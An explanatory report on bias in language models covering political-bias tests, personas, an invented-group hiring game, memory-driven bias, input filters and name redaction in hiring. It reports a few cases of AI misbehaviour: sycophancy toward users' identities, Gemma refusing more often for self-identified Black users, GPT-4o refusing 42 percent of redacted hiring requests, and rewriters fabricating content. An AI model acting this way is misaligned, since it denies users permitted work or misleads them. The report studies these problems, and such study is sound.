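OpenAI found little or no bias in answers to neutral and mildly slanted questions, and moderate bias in answers to charged ones. Charged liberal questions shifted the answers more than charged conservative ones. Escalation was among the three most common forms of bias, along with personal opinions and one-sided coverage. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. From a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent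 of answers showed any political bias.

OpenAI was testing its own products with its own grader, and a score of 0.1 is hard to interpret when even the reference answers written for the test did not score zero. The five questions on a topic also differ in content as well as tone. One asks about the role of the border and another asks why the army isn't defending it, so their ideal answers would differ too. This is therefore not a counterfactual pair test, and it can't separate the effect of angry wording from the effect of the question itself. A cleaner version would keep the request fixed ("score this applicant") and vary only how the recruiter talks about it.

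A user's opinion and identity can also affect a model separately. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 shifted their answers most when users stated their identity, but barely responded to a stated opinion. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.2 did the reverse. A company that tested a filter for slanted opinions on Kimi might conclude that the filter was unnecessary.

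### Assigned personas

A persona is an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person, such as "You are a retired nurse from Ohio". Companies use personas to set a chatbot's style, and researchers use them to simulate survey respondents. The instruction isn't prejudiced, but it gives so little detail that the model relies mostly on its own associations with retired nurses and Ohio, so a single label can affect everything it writes.

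*Bias Runs Deep* (2023) drew attention to the problem. Gupta and colleagues gave models ordinary reasoning questions and told them to answer as a member of some group, such as a physically disabled person. The models often did worse in some personas than in others, even though the correct answers were the same for all of them.

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) describes the mechanism as "self-sycophancy", in which the answer follows the model's own stereotype of the persona rather than the user's opinion, as in ordinary sycophancy. The stereotype also affected how simulated people changed their minds during a discussion, which matters for anyone hoping to use a chatbot in place of a focus group.

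Newer results on group personas are less consistent. *From Single to Societal* (2025) had several copies of a model work on problems together and calculated an "insistence" score for how firmly each stuck to its answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 59 percent with no persona, 48 percent with a Black persona and 42 percent with a White one. For GPT-4o the order was reversed, but the scores were nearly equal, at 14 percent for Black and 15 percent for White. Adding either racial persona changed Gemini's score more than switching between the two. Both models are now old.

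Models can produce stereotyped text without being given a persona. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), instructions designed to induce sycophancy made a Mistral model's writing more biased, as judged by a panel of other models, and the most flagrant examples came from the version without a persona.

### A hiring game with invented groups

In each of these cases, a reader could point to the words that caused the problem. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used prompts without such words in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*. The researchers, from Princeton and the University of Chicago, adapted a game that psychologists had already used to study people.

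The player is a hiring consultant in the fictional Toma City, whose residents come from four villages: Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, one applicant from each village applies for a job. The player picks one, learns whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if so. The 20 jobs fall into four classes according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors are high on both, lawyers on competence only, childcare aides on warmth only, and janitors on neither. Every applicant has a 90 percent chance of success in every job, but the player is not told this.

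Someone who hires a Tufa doctor and gets a good result is likely to hire another Tufa for the next medical job. The Aima applicant never gets a try, so nothing corrects the impression that Tufas make the best doctors. Psychologists call this a failure to balance exploration (trying something new) with exploitation (repeating what worked). By the end of the original experiment, people had sorted the villages into different kinds of work and rated some as more competent or caring than others.

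The main measure is the stratification index, which uses entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread:

SI = average over games of [ H(U) − average over groups of H(p) ], where H(p) = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of a group's hires that went to job class j, and U is an even spread over the four classes, for which H is 2. The index is therefore 0 if every group is spread evenly and 2 if each group works in only one class.

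| Share of a group's hires in each class | H(p) | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2 | 0 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 2 |

If hiring is even, each group gets only about ten jobs, so some clumping happens by luck and fair random hiring scores 0.25. A group that is hired only once automatically contributes 2, so the index also rises when a player neglects a group.

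Wu and colleagues tested 16 models, with 30 games for each model and type of prompt. The most advanced models in each family averaged 1.39, compared with 0.84 for people. All of these models scored above people, from 0.89 for Qwen 2.5 72B when it wrote out its reasoning first to 1.83 for OpenAI's o3. Newer and larger models stratified more than their predecessors, the opposite of the usual trend on bias benchmarks that ask single questions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku.

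The bias could have come from the invented names, if "Tufa" happened to sound more like a doctor than "Weki" did. To check, the researchers measured how much each group's jobs changed from one game to the next. On a scale where 0 means the same pattern every time, the models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, so the stereotypes mostly formed afresh in each game. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.30 without written reasoning, so the names, or their fixed order in the prompt, may have contributed to its very high stratification.

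One objection is that the models made no mistake under the game's rules. Any strategy earns 36 points on average (40 × 0.9), so sticking with Tufa doctors doesn't lower the expected score. The prompt also mentions that jobs may need different skills, and village is the only thing that distinguishes the applicants. The index measures who got which job, not whether a model holds a belief about Tufas.

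When the game's chance of success was cut to 10 percent, stratification fell, because early successes were rare and the models tried more groups. Llama 4 Maverick still scored 1.23 when it answered directly, but only 0.31 when it reasoned first. When success rates varied realistically by job, GPT-4o scored 0.82 answering directly and 0.60 reasoning first. In a similar game about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the stratification index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. Better information about individuals therefore helps, though Gemini and Claude stayed at around 0.6 even with it. A real résumé contains far more information, so the Toma City scores probably overstate the stratification an actual hiring tool would produce.

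The researchers also tried three fairness reminders, which helped some models somewhat. One added "Try to be fair in your decisions" to the instructions, another listed equality and fairness among the assistant's values, and the last described a city that valued diversity. A bonus worked much better. It added 1/(1 + n) points for each hire, where n was the number of people from the same group already hired in that class of job. The first Tufa hired in medicine therefore earned one extra point, the second half a point, and the third one-third of a point. With this bonus, nearly every model except Gemini spread the groups more evenly than random hiring would have.

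The bonus changes the model's task from finding good hires to finding good hires from varied groups. Wu and colleagues note that it can reduce the number of successful hires if groups really differ in, say, education. An American employer who applied it to real ethnic groups would be committing disparate treatment.

No filter for prejudiced words could have caught this bias. The prompts contained job titles, four made-up village names and a record of results, such as a point earned for recommending a Tufa as a doctor. Each line was true and inoffensive. The stereotype existed only in the pattern the model drew from those lines, after the first prompt had passed the filter. Deleting the village names would have prevented it, but the filter would have needed "Tufa" on a list of groups, and the model would have been left with four identical applicants. With real applicants, a model could form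 the same kind of rule about a school or a postcode.

### Feedback between users and models

The hiring game keeps its record within one conversation. Many assistants now have long-term memory, which saves earlier exchanges and adds relevant ones to later prompts. If a recruiter complains about working mothers in March, that complaint could reach the model along with Maria Lopez's application in June, even if the June request is neutral.

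Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, simulated this over 100 turns with six models and three memory systems. The simulated user asked exam questions and put as many as 30 percent of them inside a biased anecdote, such as a work setback blamed on some group. Every 20 turns, the researchers had the model score people who were identical except for their group. They measured bias as the standard deviation of the groups' average scores, on a scale of 0 to 100.

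In a test with 30 percent biased anecdotes and a memory system called Mem0, DeepSeek V3.1's bias grew by 5.65 points in 80 turns, while Claude 3 Haiku's grew by 0.72. Ma and colleagues conclude that closed commercial models are more stable than open ones, but their results are more mixed. With another memory system, LangMem, Claude's bias grew by 2.43 points and DeepSeek's by 2.31. How the software selects memories may matter as much as the model.

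The anecdotes also affected groups they didn't mention. When the researchers planted one type of bias and tested for a different one, bias rose in 70 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent expected if the anecdotes had no such effect. Remarks about poor people being unreliable, for example, often went along with harsher scores for racial minorities. Remarks about age tended to reduce other biases, perhaps because they directed the model's attention to speed and efficiency. A general instruction to stay neutral had little effect. Having a second model label biased memories before the first one used them cut the growth in bias roughly in half, provided the second model was capable.

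For a full feedback loop, the model's answers must also change the user. The best-known evidence is *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), which reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In one, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad on average, and leaned slightly towards sad. An image classifier trained on their answers leaned further towards sad. New participants who saw the classifier's answers then became more inclined to say "sad", and the effect was stronger than when people saw other people's answers. In another experiment, people who saw AI-generated pictures of financial managers, most of them White men, became more likely to pick a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager.

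Those experiments used faces and pictures, so they don't establish how much a recruiter would learn from a chatbot's scores. The loop can also help people, since participants who worked with an accurate algorithm made better judgements afterwards. A model might do some good by rejecting the recruiter's remark about women and explaining why, but it can't do that if a filter has silently deleted the remark.

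## How do input filters find explicit bias, and how often do they err?

To find the recruiter's remark about women before deleting it, a filter can match words against a list, score the whole text, tag names and personal details, or have a second language model rewrite the query.

### How each filter works

The simplest filter compares each word in the query with a list of banned terms, then deletes the matches or blocks the query. This is fast, and anyone can check why the filter acted, but it ignores meaning. A list of slurs would match nothing in the Maria Lopez query, while a list of group labels would match "mother", "women's" and "women".

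A classifier gives the text as a whole a score, usually between 0 and 1. To build one, people label thousands of texts as hateful or harmless, and training adjusts the program until hateful texts tend to score higher. The operator chooses the threshold above which the software blocks a text.

In the simplest classifiers, each word has a weight learned from the labelled examples. The program adds the weights to a starting value to get a total z, then converts z to a score with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose the starting value is −2, "damn" adds 1 and "gay" adds 1.5. "The wedding was damn good" has a total of −1 and a score of 0.27. "The gay wedding was damn good" has a total of 0.5 and a score of 0.62, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks it.

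A classifier gives "gay" a positive weight if the word appears mostly in the hateful training examples, as it often does. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) searched HateXplain, a widely used collection of labelled posts, for neutral words that name minority groups. Annotators had marked 85 percent of the sentences containing those words as hate speech. A classifier trained on such data can score well by treating a group's name as a sign of hate speech.

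Newer classifiers take context into account, and many are adapted language models. *Opir* (2026) traces this approach to Meta's Llama Guard, a general model that Meta trained further on labelled examples in six categories of harm. It takes a written policy and a text and classifies the text as "safe" or "unsafe". Developers can also ask a general model whether a text is hateful, without the extra training.

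A tagger labels each word or phrase as a person's name, an address, a phone number or none of these, and the software replaces the tagged parts with placeholders. Taggers exist mainly to protect privacy. A standard one would remove "Maria Lopez" but has no reason to touch "mother" or the remark about women. (Whether removing her name makes the score any fairer is a separate question.)

A rewriter is a second language model that edits the query before the main model receives it. *UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source version. The model picks out each biased phrase, classifies the type of bias, rates its severity, explains the choice and suggests a neutral replacement. It also produces a neutral version of the whole text.

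How much a rewriter removes depends on its instructions. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a rewriter is instructed to remove names, pronouns, group membership and the user's opinions, and to keep only the facts that the answer should depend on. An auditor then compares the model's answers to the original and stripped versions, much as in a counterfactual pair test. *Acmite* (2026), a method for reducing gender bias in models, includes an instruction to keep the mention of a group and remove only the stereotyped generalisation about it.

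Here is what the main model might receive in each case. The rewritten versions are only examples, since a rewriter can word the same request in many ways.

| Filter | What is left of the query |
|---|---|
| None, or a list of slurs | Score Maria Lopez, a mother of two, captain of the women's chess team. Women tend to leave this job. |
| List of group labels | Score Maria Lopez, a [removed] of two, captain of the [removed] chess team. [removed] tend to leave this job. |
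| Classifier | Everything if the score is below the threshold, and nothing if it is above |
| Name tagger | Score [NAME], a mother of two, captain of the women's chess team. Women tend to leave this job. |
| Rewriter that strips group and opinion | Score this candidate, who captains a chess team. |
| Rewriter that keeps the group | Score Maria Lopez, a mother of two, captain of the women's chess team. How long people stay in a job depends on the individual. |

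The list of group labels does badly here. It leaves her first name, so most readers could fill in all three gaps, and it removes only the subject of the recruiter's claim. The stripping rewriter removes the whole claim but also drops the mention of the children, which the recruiter may or may not have wanted. The other rewriter adds a sentence that the recruiter didn't write and may not believe.

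### Mention, insult and quotation

A query can name a group without disparaging it, as the mention of the women's chess team does. A person can also repeat a prejudiced claim to reject it, as in "My colleague thinks women leave this job. Ignore that and score Lopez on her experience." This query contains almost all the same words as the biased version. If a filter blocks it, a recruiter who was trying to be fair is refused.

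Harmless mentions still cause errors. In one example from *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a writer describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, flagged the text as unsafe. Hartmann and colleagues examined samples of false alarms from five commercial moderation services and recorded the likely reason for each. The share of recorded reasons that were neutral or purely descriptive statements about a group ranged from 22 percent for Perspective, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, to 53 percent for Google's Natural Language service.

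Even newer models have trouble with quotations. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current models as hate-speech classifiers in September 2026. One, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 texts that quoted hate speech to challenge it. Its written explanations often identified the quotation but still cited the quoted words as objectionable.

Filters also mistake rudeness for prejudice. All four of Wang and Song's models made the same mistake on 26 texts, 24 of which were abuse that targeted no protected group, such as "You are human garbage." *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) tested AutoMod, the automatic chat filter on the streaming site Twitch. AutoMod raised few false alarms overall, but in the dataset where it raised the most, nearly 73 percent of the wrongly flagged texts contained swear words. Such a filter might therefore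 be more likely to flag a recruiter's swearing about a broken printer than a calm argument that mothers make poor employees.

### Why polite prejudice is harder to find

A slur is strong evidence of prejudice on its own, because people rarely use one in a harmless query. The words in "women tend to leave this job" are all common and inoffensive, so a classifier can find the prejudice only in how they combine. Researchers call serious cases of this kind implicit hate, which *When to Invoke* (2026) defines as harm conveyed through coded language, stereotypes, insinuation or context.

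Pleasant words can make detection worse. Hartmann and colleagues calculated which words had pushed hateful texts below the threshold and found terms such as "lucky", "health" and "brave". A prejudiced argument can include several pleasant words, as when someone writes that women are wonderful with children and would be happier at home.

A sentence's meaning may also depend on its context. A filter that scores "women tend to leave this job" on its own cannot distinguish a report on staff turnover, where the finding might prompt the company to improve parental leave, from a request to score Lopez.

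Hartmann and colleagues measured the difference by sending the same services explicit and implicit hate speech, along with equal numbers of harmless texts. The explicit examples came from Civil Comments, a set of online comments, and the implicit ones from ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-written statements about minorities.

| Service | Explicit: false alarms | Explicit: missed | Implicit: false alarms | Implicit: missed |
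|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

All five services missed more of the implicit hate. OpenAI's published miss rate of 33.2 percent is probably too low. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, the study's 70.3 percent accuracy for OpenAI implies a miss rate of about 54 percent. The same calculation matches the published figures for the other four services.

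The comparison is imperfect. The explicit comments were longer, at about 48 words on average, which gave the services more text to assess. Artificial sentences may also be unusual in ways unrelated to politeness. But in a third dataset of implicit bias, written by people, the services still missed between 22 and 55 percent of the examples. The tests date from 2024, and the companies may have changed their services since.

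Newer general models can do better. Hu's example of a polite but exclusionary sentence is "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools". Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B flagged it, but OLMo 2 7B, a small open model, did not. Mistral also flagged the harmless story about coming out, so it may tend to flag anything that mentions a minority, which would partly explain its success here.

Some kinds of stereotype may be easier to recognise than others. Kazi, Young and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Implicit and Explicit Biases in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 to pick the stereotype out of three sentences. It was right 82 percent of the time for race but only 61 percent for gender, compared with 33 percent for guessing. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but much newer ones show a similar weakness in cases involving women.

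### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a company receives 10,000 queries, of which 200 contain prejudice. Its filter catches 90 percent of the prejudiced queries and wrongly flags 3 percent of the others.

- Correct flags: 200 × 0.90 = 180
- False alarms: 9,800 × 0.03 = 294
- Share of flags that are correct: 180/(180 + 294) = 0.38, or 38 percent

The filter catches 90 percent of prejudiced queries and wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless ones. Because harmless queries are 49 times as common, 62 percent of the queries it flags are harmless.

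The share of a filter's flags that are correct is pr/(pr + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of queries that are prejudiced, r is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the false-alarm rate on queries that are not prejudiced. For 90 percent of its flags to be correct, this filter could raise at most 20 false alarms, a rate of about 0.2 percent. None of the services in the table above has a false-alarm rate close to that low.

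Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it also makes the filter catch less. On the implicit examples, Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of harmless texts but caught only 24.6 percent of hateful ones. At those rates, it would produce 49 correct flags and 118 false alarms in the company's 10,000 queries, so only 29 percent of its flags would be correct.

The real rate of prejudice may be much lower than 2 percent. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) asked trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022. Across eight languages, an average of 0.29 percent were hateful. At that rate, 29 of every 10,000 texts would be hateful. The example filter would catch 26 of them and wrongly flag 299 other texts, so only 8 percent of its flags would be correct. Queries to a hiring tool differ from tweets,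 and mild prejudice is surely more common than outright hate, so the rate of prejudice in recruiters' queries is unknown.

Tonneau and colleagues then tried several classifiers on the tweets, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1. No threshold kept both false alarms and misses low in any language, and GPT-5.1 caught most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging many that weren't hateful. Of the tweets in the top 0.5 percent by hate score, 38 percent were offensive but attacked no protected group. The classifiers were much better at ranking, and about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2 percent of scores. Ranking helps a social network, where moderators can review the highest-scoring tweets first, but it is less useful when a recruiter is waiting for an answer, unless the company is willing to delay the query until someone has read it.

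Hu's benchmark compares current filters on about 1,400 texts from seven older tests. Half of the texts are harmful, and the harms include violence and crime as well as prejudice. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85 percent of the harmless texts, while OLMo 2 7B flagged only 10 percent but missed 54 percent of the harmful ones. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 mini did better, flagging 9.7 percent of the harmless texts and missing 19.4 percent of the harmful ones. At those rates, the company's 10,000 queries would yield 161 correct flags and 951 false alarms, so 14 percent of the flags would be correct. That share would probably be higher in everyday use, because some of the harmless texts were designed to make a cautious model flag them.

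Hu also tested four models built as filters. All raised fewer false alarms than the average general model, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 percent of harmful texts and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2 percent. ShieldGemma covers only four types of harm, which explains many of its misses. A company that installs a filter should check whether the filter's policy covers prejudice, including the mild kind that a recruiter is likely to write.

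### Errors by group

A filter with high overall accuracy can still protect some groups better than others. Wang and Song checked for this by applying a counterfactual pair test to the filter. They used HateCheck, a 2021 test set that includes 421 sentence patterns, each filled in with seven different groups.

All four models scored above 95 percent on the full test set, where the score is the average of their accuracy on hateful texts and their accuracy on harmless ones. But Tencent's Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3 Flash. MiniMax missed only two hateful statements about women.

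Wang and Song compared the models' explanations for these verdicts. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but the same sentence about trans people as hatred of a group. The interpretation shouldn't depend on the group, even if it's debatable whether "women like you" refers to one person or to women in general. The same contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 patterns that Hy4 got wrong for women and right for at least one other group. A model's explanation may not reveal how it reached a verdict, so this is better evidence of inconsistency than of its cause.

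Giving the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex, didn't reliably narrow the gap for women. The gap fell to 6.7 points with Hy4 and 2.6 with DeepSeek, but both changes could be due to chance. The definition also raised Hy4's excess misses for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. It doesn't list immigration status, and Hy4's explanations cited that omission.

This is bad news for Maria Lopez, because the remark in her query is about women and is far milder than anything in HateCheck. But all four models come from Chinese companies and were tested in English, so the gap may differ in other filters.

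False alarms also vary by group, partly because of the test material. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of the harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6 percent for any other group. Eight of the 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, and HateCheck includes such examples for only some groups. On identical sentences, the false alarm rate for Black people was 3.6 points higher, with a range of uncertainty that extended almost down to zero.

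The commercial services had larger problems in 2024. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful. Hartmann and colleagues also swapped group names in otherwise identical sentences. Words for LGBTQ people raised the hate scores most consistently, and "gay" had a much larger effect than "LGBTQ".

### Errors by dialect

A filter can penalise a group that the query never names. The best-known evidence is a 2019 study of African American English by Sap and colleagues. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that people who labelled tweets for hate-speech datasets had marked this dialect as toxic more often, and classifiers trained on the labels learned to do the same. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect. Labellers became less likely to call a tweet offensive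 when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect it was probably in, so part of the bias came from people misjudging unfamiliar speech.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same pattern that year with classifiers trained on five different sets of tweets. Newer work suggests that the problem persists. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity classifier wrongly flagged harmless text in African American English more often than harmless text in standard English at every threshold except the extremes, so an operator could not fix the disparity by moving the threshold to another useful setting. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that SpanEmo, a program that detects emotions, had a false-positive rate of 25 percent on text with few features of African American English and 60 percent on text with many.

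The main model can also act as a filter by refusing to answer. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, collected over 24,000 responses from two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B. The prompts asked for a one-sentence response to an unfinished Wikipedia sentence about gender, race, religion or politics. In some prompts the user stated an identity, such as being a Black man who worked in sales, while in others only the dialect suggested one.

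Gemma refused 7.5 percentage points more often when the user said he was Black than when he said he was White, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. It also refused more often when the user said he was Black than when dialect implied it. Qwen refused no prompts, so the result comes from only one model.

Haq and Saldías attribute the refusals to safety training that reacts to explicit group labels. They may be right, but only 38 of the 1,743 refusals cited a policy or declined outright. The rest were responses such as asking for the full prompt, which could also be confusion over an unfinished sentence. Either way, Black users who mentioned their race would have had to ask again more often. If the label triggers the refusals, deleting it might help these users, although some requests, such as a question about racial discrimination, make no sense without it.

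### How well do rewriters work?

A rewriter can remove the prejudice from a useful request and keep the rest, instead of allowing or blocking the whole request as a classifier does. But it can also leave bias in, change harmless text or add made-up content.

Language models were not very good at detecting bias in 2024. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) tested several on edits to Wikipedia, which requires a neutral point of view. They recognised biased edits with 64 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were better at fixing biased edits, removing 79 percent of the words that human editors had removed, but they also made many changes that neutrality didn't require. Members of the public still tended to rate the models' versions as more neutral than the editors'.

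Radwan and colleagues tested two sizes of their rewriter on 350 news passages, half of them biased. They used GPT-4o mini to assign most of the quality scores.

| | Smaller model (4B) | Larger model (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Bias removed | 57.5% | 60.6% |
| Biased words found | 85% | 71% |
| Fabricated content | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| Avoiding needless edits (out of 5) | 3.97 | 4.44 |

The smaller model found more of the biased words but also more often altered text that was already fine. Neither removed much more than three fifths of the bias. News articles are longer and more carefully written than most queries, so the rates for a recruiter's message could differ.

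The fabrication rate is the most worrying figure for hiring. If a rewriter adds a qualification that Lopez doesn't have, or drops one that she does, the main model scores her on the wrong qualifications. The recruiter couldn't tell, because the answer would look normal. Radwan and colleagues recommend their tool as an assistant for human reviewers, who can inspect and reject its changes. A hiring tool could likewise show the recruiter each rewritten query before sending it, though this would add a step each time.

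## Does deleting names and group labels equalise decisions?

Prejudice is hard for a filter to find because it depends on meaning. Names are much easier to find, especially when a form has a field for them. The argument for deleting them is that a name can't affect a model's decision if the model never receives it. Deletion doesn't require retraining the model or prompting it to be fair. It also works without knowing which group the model favours, which is useful because studies have found biases in opposite directions.

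Names may also affect more decisions than the average gap suggests. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap, 3.01 percentage points in favour of Black names. But it gave different answers to the two halves of a pair in 3,643 of the 24,024 pairs (15 percent). Roughly 2,180 of those differences favoured the Black candidate and 1,460 the White candidate, so most of them cancelled out in the average. With Gemma 4 31B, the answers differed in only 2 percent of pairs. A candidate who loses an interview because of a name is not helped when someone from the other group loses one too, and deleting the names should protect both.

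### A test on Japanese résumés

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested this remedy. They took 60 real, anonymised American résumés, half from finance and half from healthcare, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 convert them to the *rirekisho*, Japan's standard résumé format. Five models scored each résumé from 1 to 10 for a high-status job and a low-status job in its field (finance manager and secretary, or doctor and nurse).

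The researchers chose 12 pairs of male and female first names whose final sound and final written character strongly signal sex in Japanese. Every candidate had the surname Sato. The models received each résumé under all 24 names in three conditions: with the name visible, with an added instruction to ignore it, and with the name deleted. The total was 60 × 2 × 24 × 5 × 3 = 43,200 calls.

With the names visible, women scored 0.162 points higher than men on average, or about one extra point for every six applications. They scored higher for all four jobs. Women also scored 0.141 points higher for fit with Japanese workplace culture, which is surprising because they hold about 11 percent of management posts in Japan.

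Hoffstedde and colleagues measured the size of the preference as the average difference within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences. It was 0.383 for GPT-4o, 0.343 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.310 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.153 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.072 for Llama 3.3 70B. Only Llama's was too small to be statistically significant.

The instruction was to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The average gap fell only to 0.137 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. The effect size fell to 0.287 for GPT-4o, 0.242 for Gemini and 0.081 for DeepSeek, but rose to 0.125 for Llama. All five models significantly favoured women's names with the instruction in place. Hoffstedde and colleagues conclude that the instruction failed in every model, which is slightly too strong given that DeepSeek's preference fell by almost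 half. They tried only one wording of the instruction.

Deleting the name worked far better. The researchers used OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open tagger, to replace names with bracketed placeholders, and it found every name. Among the four models they could analyse, removing names reduced the preference for women by 0.135 points, from 0.139 to almost zero. Men's scores hardly changed, which suggests that the models had been raising scores slightly for women's names rather than lowering them for men's.

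The fifth model, GPT-4o, refused 42 percent of the redacted requests. Hoffstedde and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the model's safety filter and the placeholder, which labelled the candidate a "private person". They left GPT-4o out of the analysis because the requests it refused may have differed from those it answered. GPT-4o also had the strongest preference for women, so it was the model that most needed the remedy. A more neutral placeholder might have avoided the refusals, but the researchers didn't try another.

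### Why the gap had to disappear

The result is less impressive than it looks. The name was the only signal of sex that the researchers varied, so any system that deletes names will pass this name-swap test. After redaction, the applications of Haruto Sato and Honoka Sato were identical, so any remaining gap could only be noise, as Hoffstedde and colleagues acknowledge.

The experiment shows that the filter worked on these forms and that the models had been using the name. It can't show how much bias would remain in a résumé with other signs of the applicant's sex. A real *rirekisho* normally includes a photograph, so deleting the name would leave the applicant's face visible. Maria Lopez's application would still mention a mother and a women's chess team. How much a model can infer after a filter has removed all such labels is a separate question.

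Hoffstedde and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which should make a model score identical prompts the same way, yet 17 percent of the identical pairs received different scores. The standard deviation of these differences was 0.572 points, about three and a half times the average advantage for women. Redaction removes the small systematic difference but leaves this larger random one, which a company could reduce by averaging several scores for each application. Some of the changed answers in Gao and colleagues' audit may be the same kind of noise, since they also used a temperature of 0 and asked for each decision once.

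### Neutral labels and the candidate listed first

Recruiters often compare applicants instead of scoring them one at a time. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs and asked which candidate was more qualified. The experiment covered 70 professions, with ten job descriptions each. The CVs were written by models told to leave out any sign of gender, so the name at the top was the only clue to it. Rozado submitted each pair twice, swapping the names the second time.

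The models picked the woman 56.9 percent of the time, and every model significantly favoured women. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the figure to 58.9 percent. The preference was much weaker when the models scored CVs one at a time. The average effect size was then 0.09, and no model's gap was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Filtering could therefore reduce bias more in a tool that makes head-to-head choices.

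Rozado then replaced the men's names with "Candidate A" and the women's with "Candidate B". The models chose Candidate A 52.3 percent of the time. They had no information about gender, so this showed a slight preference for the letter A, not a bias towards men. When Rozado alternated the labels between men and women, the models chose men and women equally often. As in the Japanese experiment, only chance could have produced a different result, and Rozado calls it a sanity check.

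Neutral labels didn't remove a larger bias towards the candidate listed first. In the experiment with names, the models chose that candidate 63.5 percent of the time, a lead of 27 percentage points over the second candidate, while women's lead over men was about 14 points. Of the 22 models, 21 significantly favoured the first candidate and one favoured the second. If a hiring tool lists applicants alphabetically, Lopez gets an advantage over Walsh, and deleting the surnames after sorting wouldn't remove it.

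The order of the candidates seems to have mattered less in the newer models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested, though their test also allowed ties, unlike Rozado's. A hiring tool can check for this effect by submitting the candidates in both orders and seeing whether the same person is chosen.

Rozado recommends much the same in a later report on promotions, layoffs, evictions and other decisions. According to the Manhattan Institute's *New Report* (2026), removing explicit gender and ethnicity fields greatly reduced or eliminated the gaps. Rozado advises hiding names too, randomising the order, averaging repeated answers, and continuing to check the outcomes for each group.

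### Real applications

Real applicants differ in more than their names, so invented or matched résumés can't show what redaction does to a real applicant pool. Gaebler and colleagues tested redaction on their 801 applications for teaching posts in Texas. They removed names, titles, pronouns and colleges, along with references to a spouse, parenthood, race or appearance. GPT-3.5 then rated the redacted versions.

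The ratio between groups' pass rates changed relatively little. As before, the groups were close to parity at the lowest pass mark, with some signs of disparity at higher ones. The model may have inferred each applicant's race and sex from the remaining information. Or the groups' applications may have differed in quality, in which case redaction would not, and arguably should not, remove the disparity.

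A third possibility is that redaction had little to remove. The published version of the study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), again found a slight preference for women and non-White candidates. In its supplemental material, which covers 11 models, the resulting differences in hiring rates are a few percentage points. Removing an effect that small would barely change a ratio that can be estimated only roughly from 801 applications.

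Hoffstedde and colleagues cite this research as recommending that employers hide names as a baseline safeguard. Gaebler and colleagues are more cautious in their 2024 paper, calling blinding a natural strategy but warning that a system built to ignore names could still infer people's group membership and penalise them for it.

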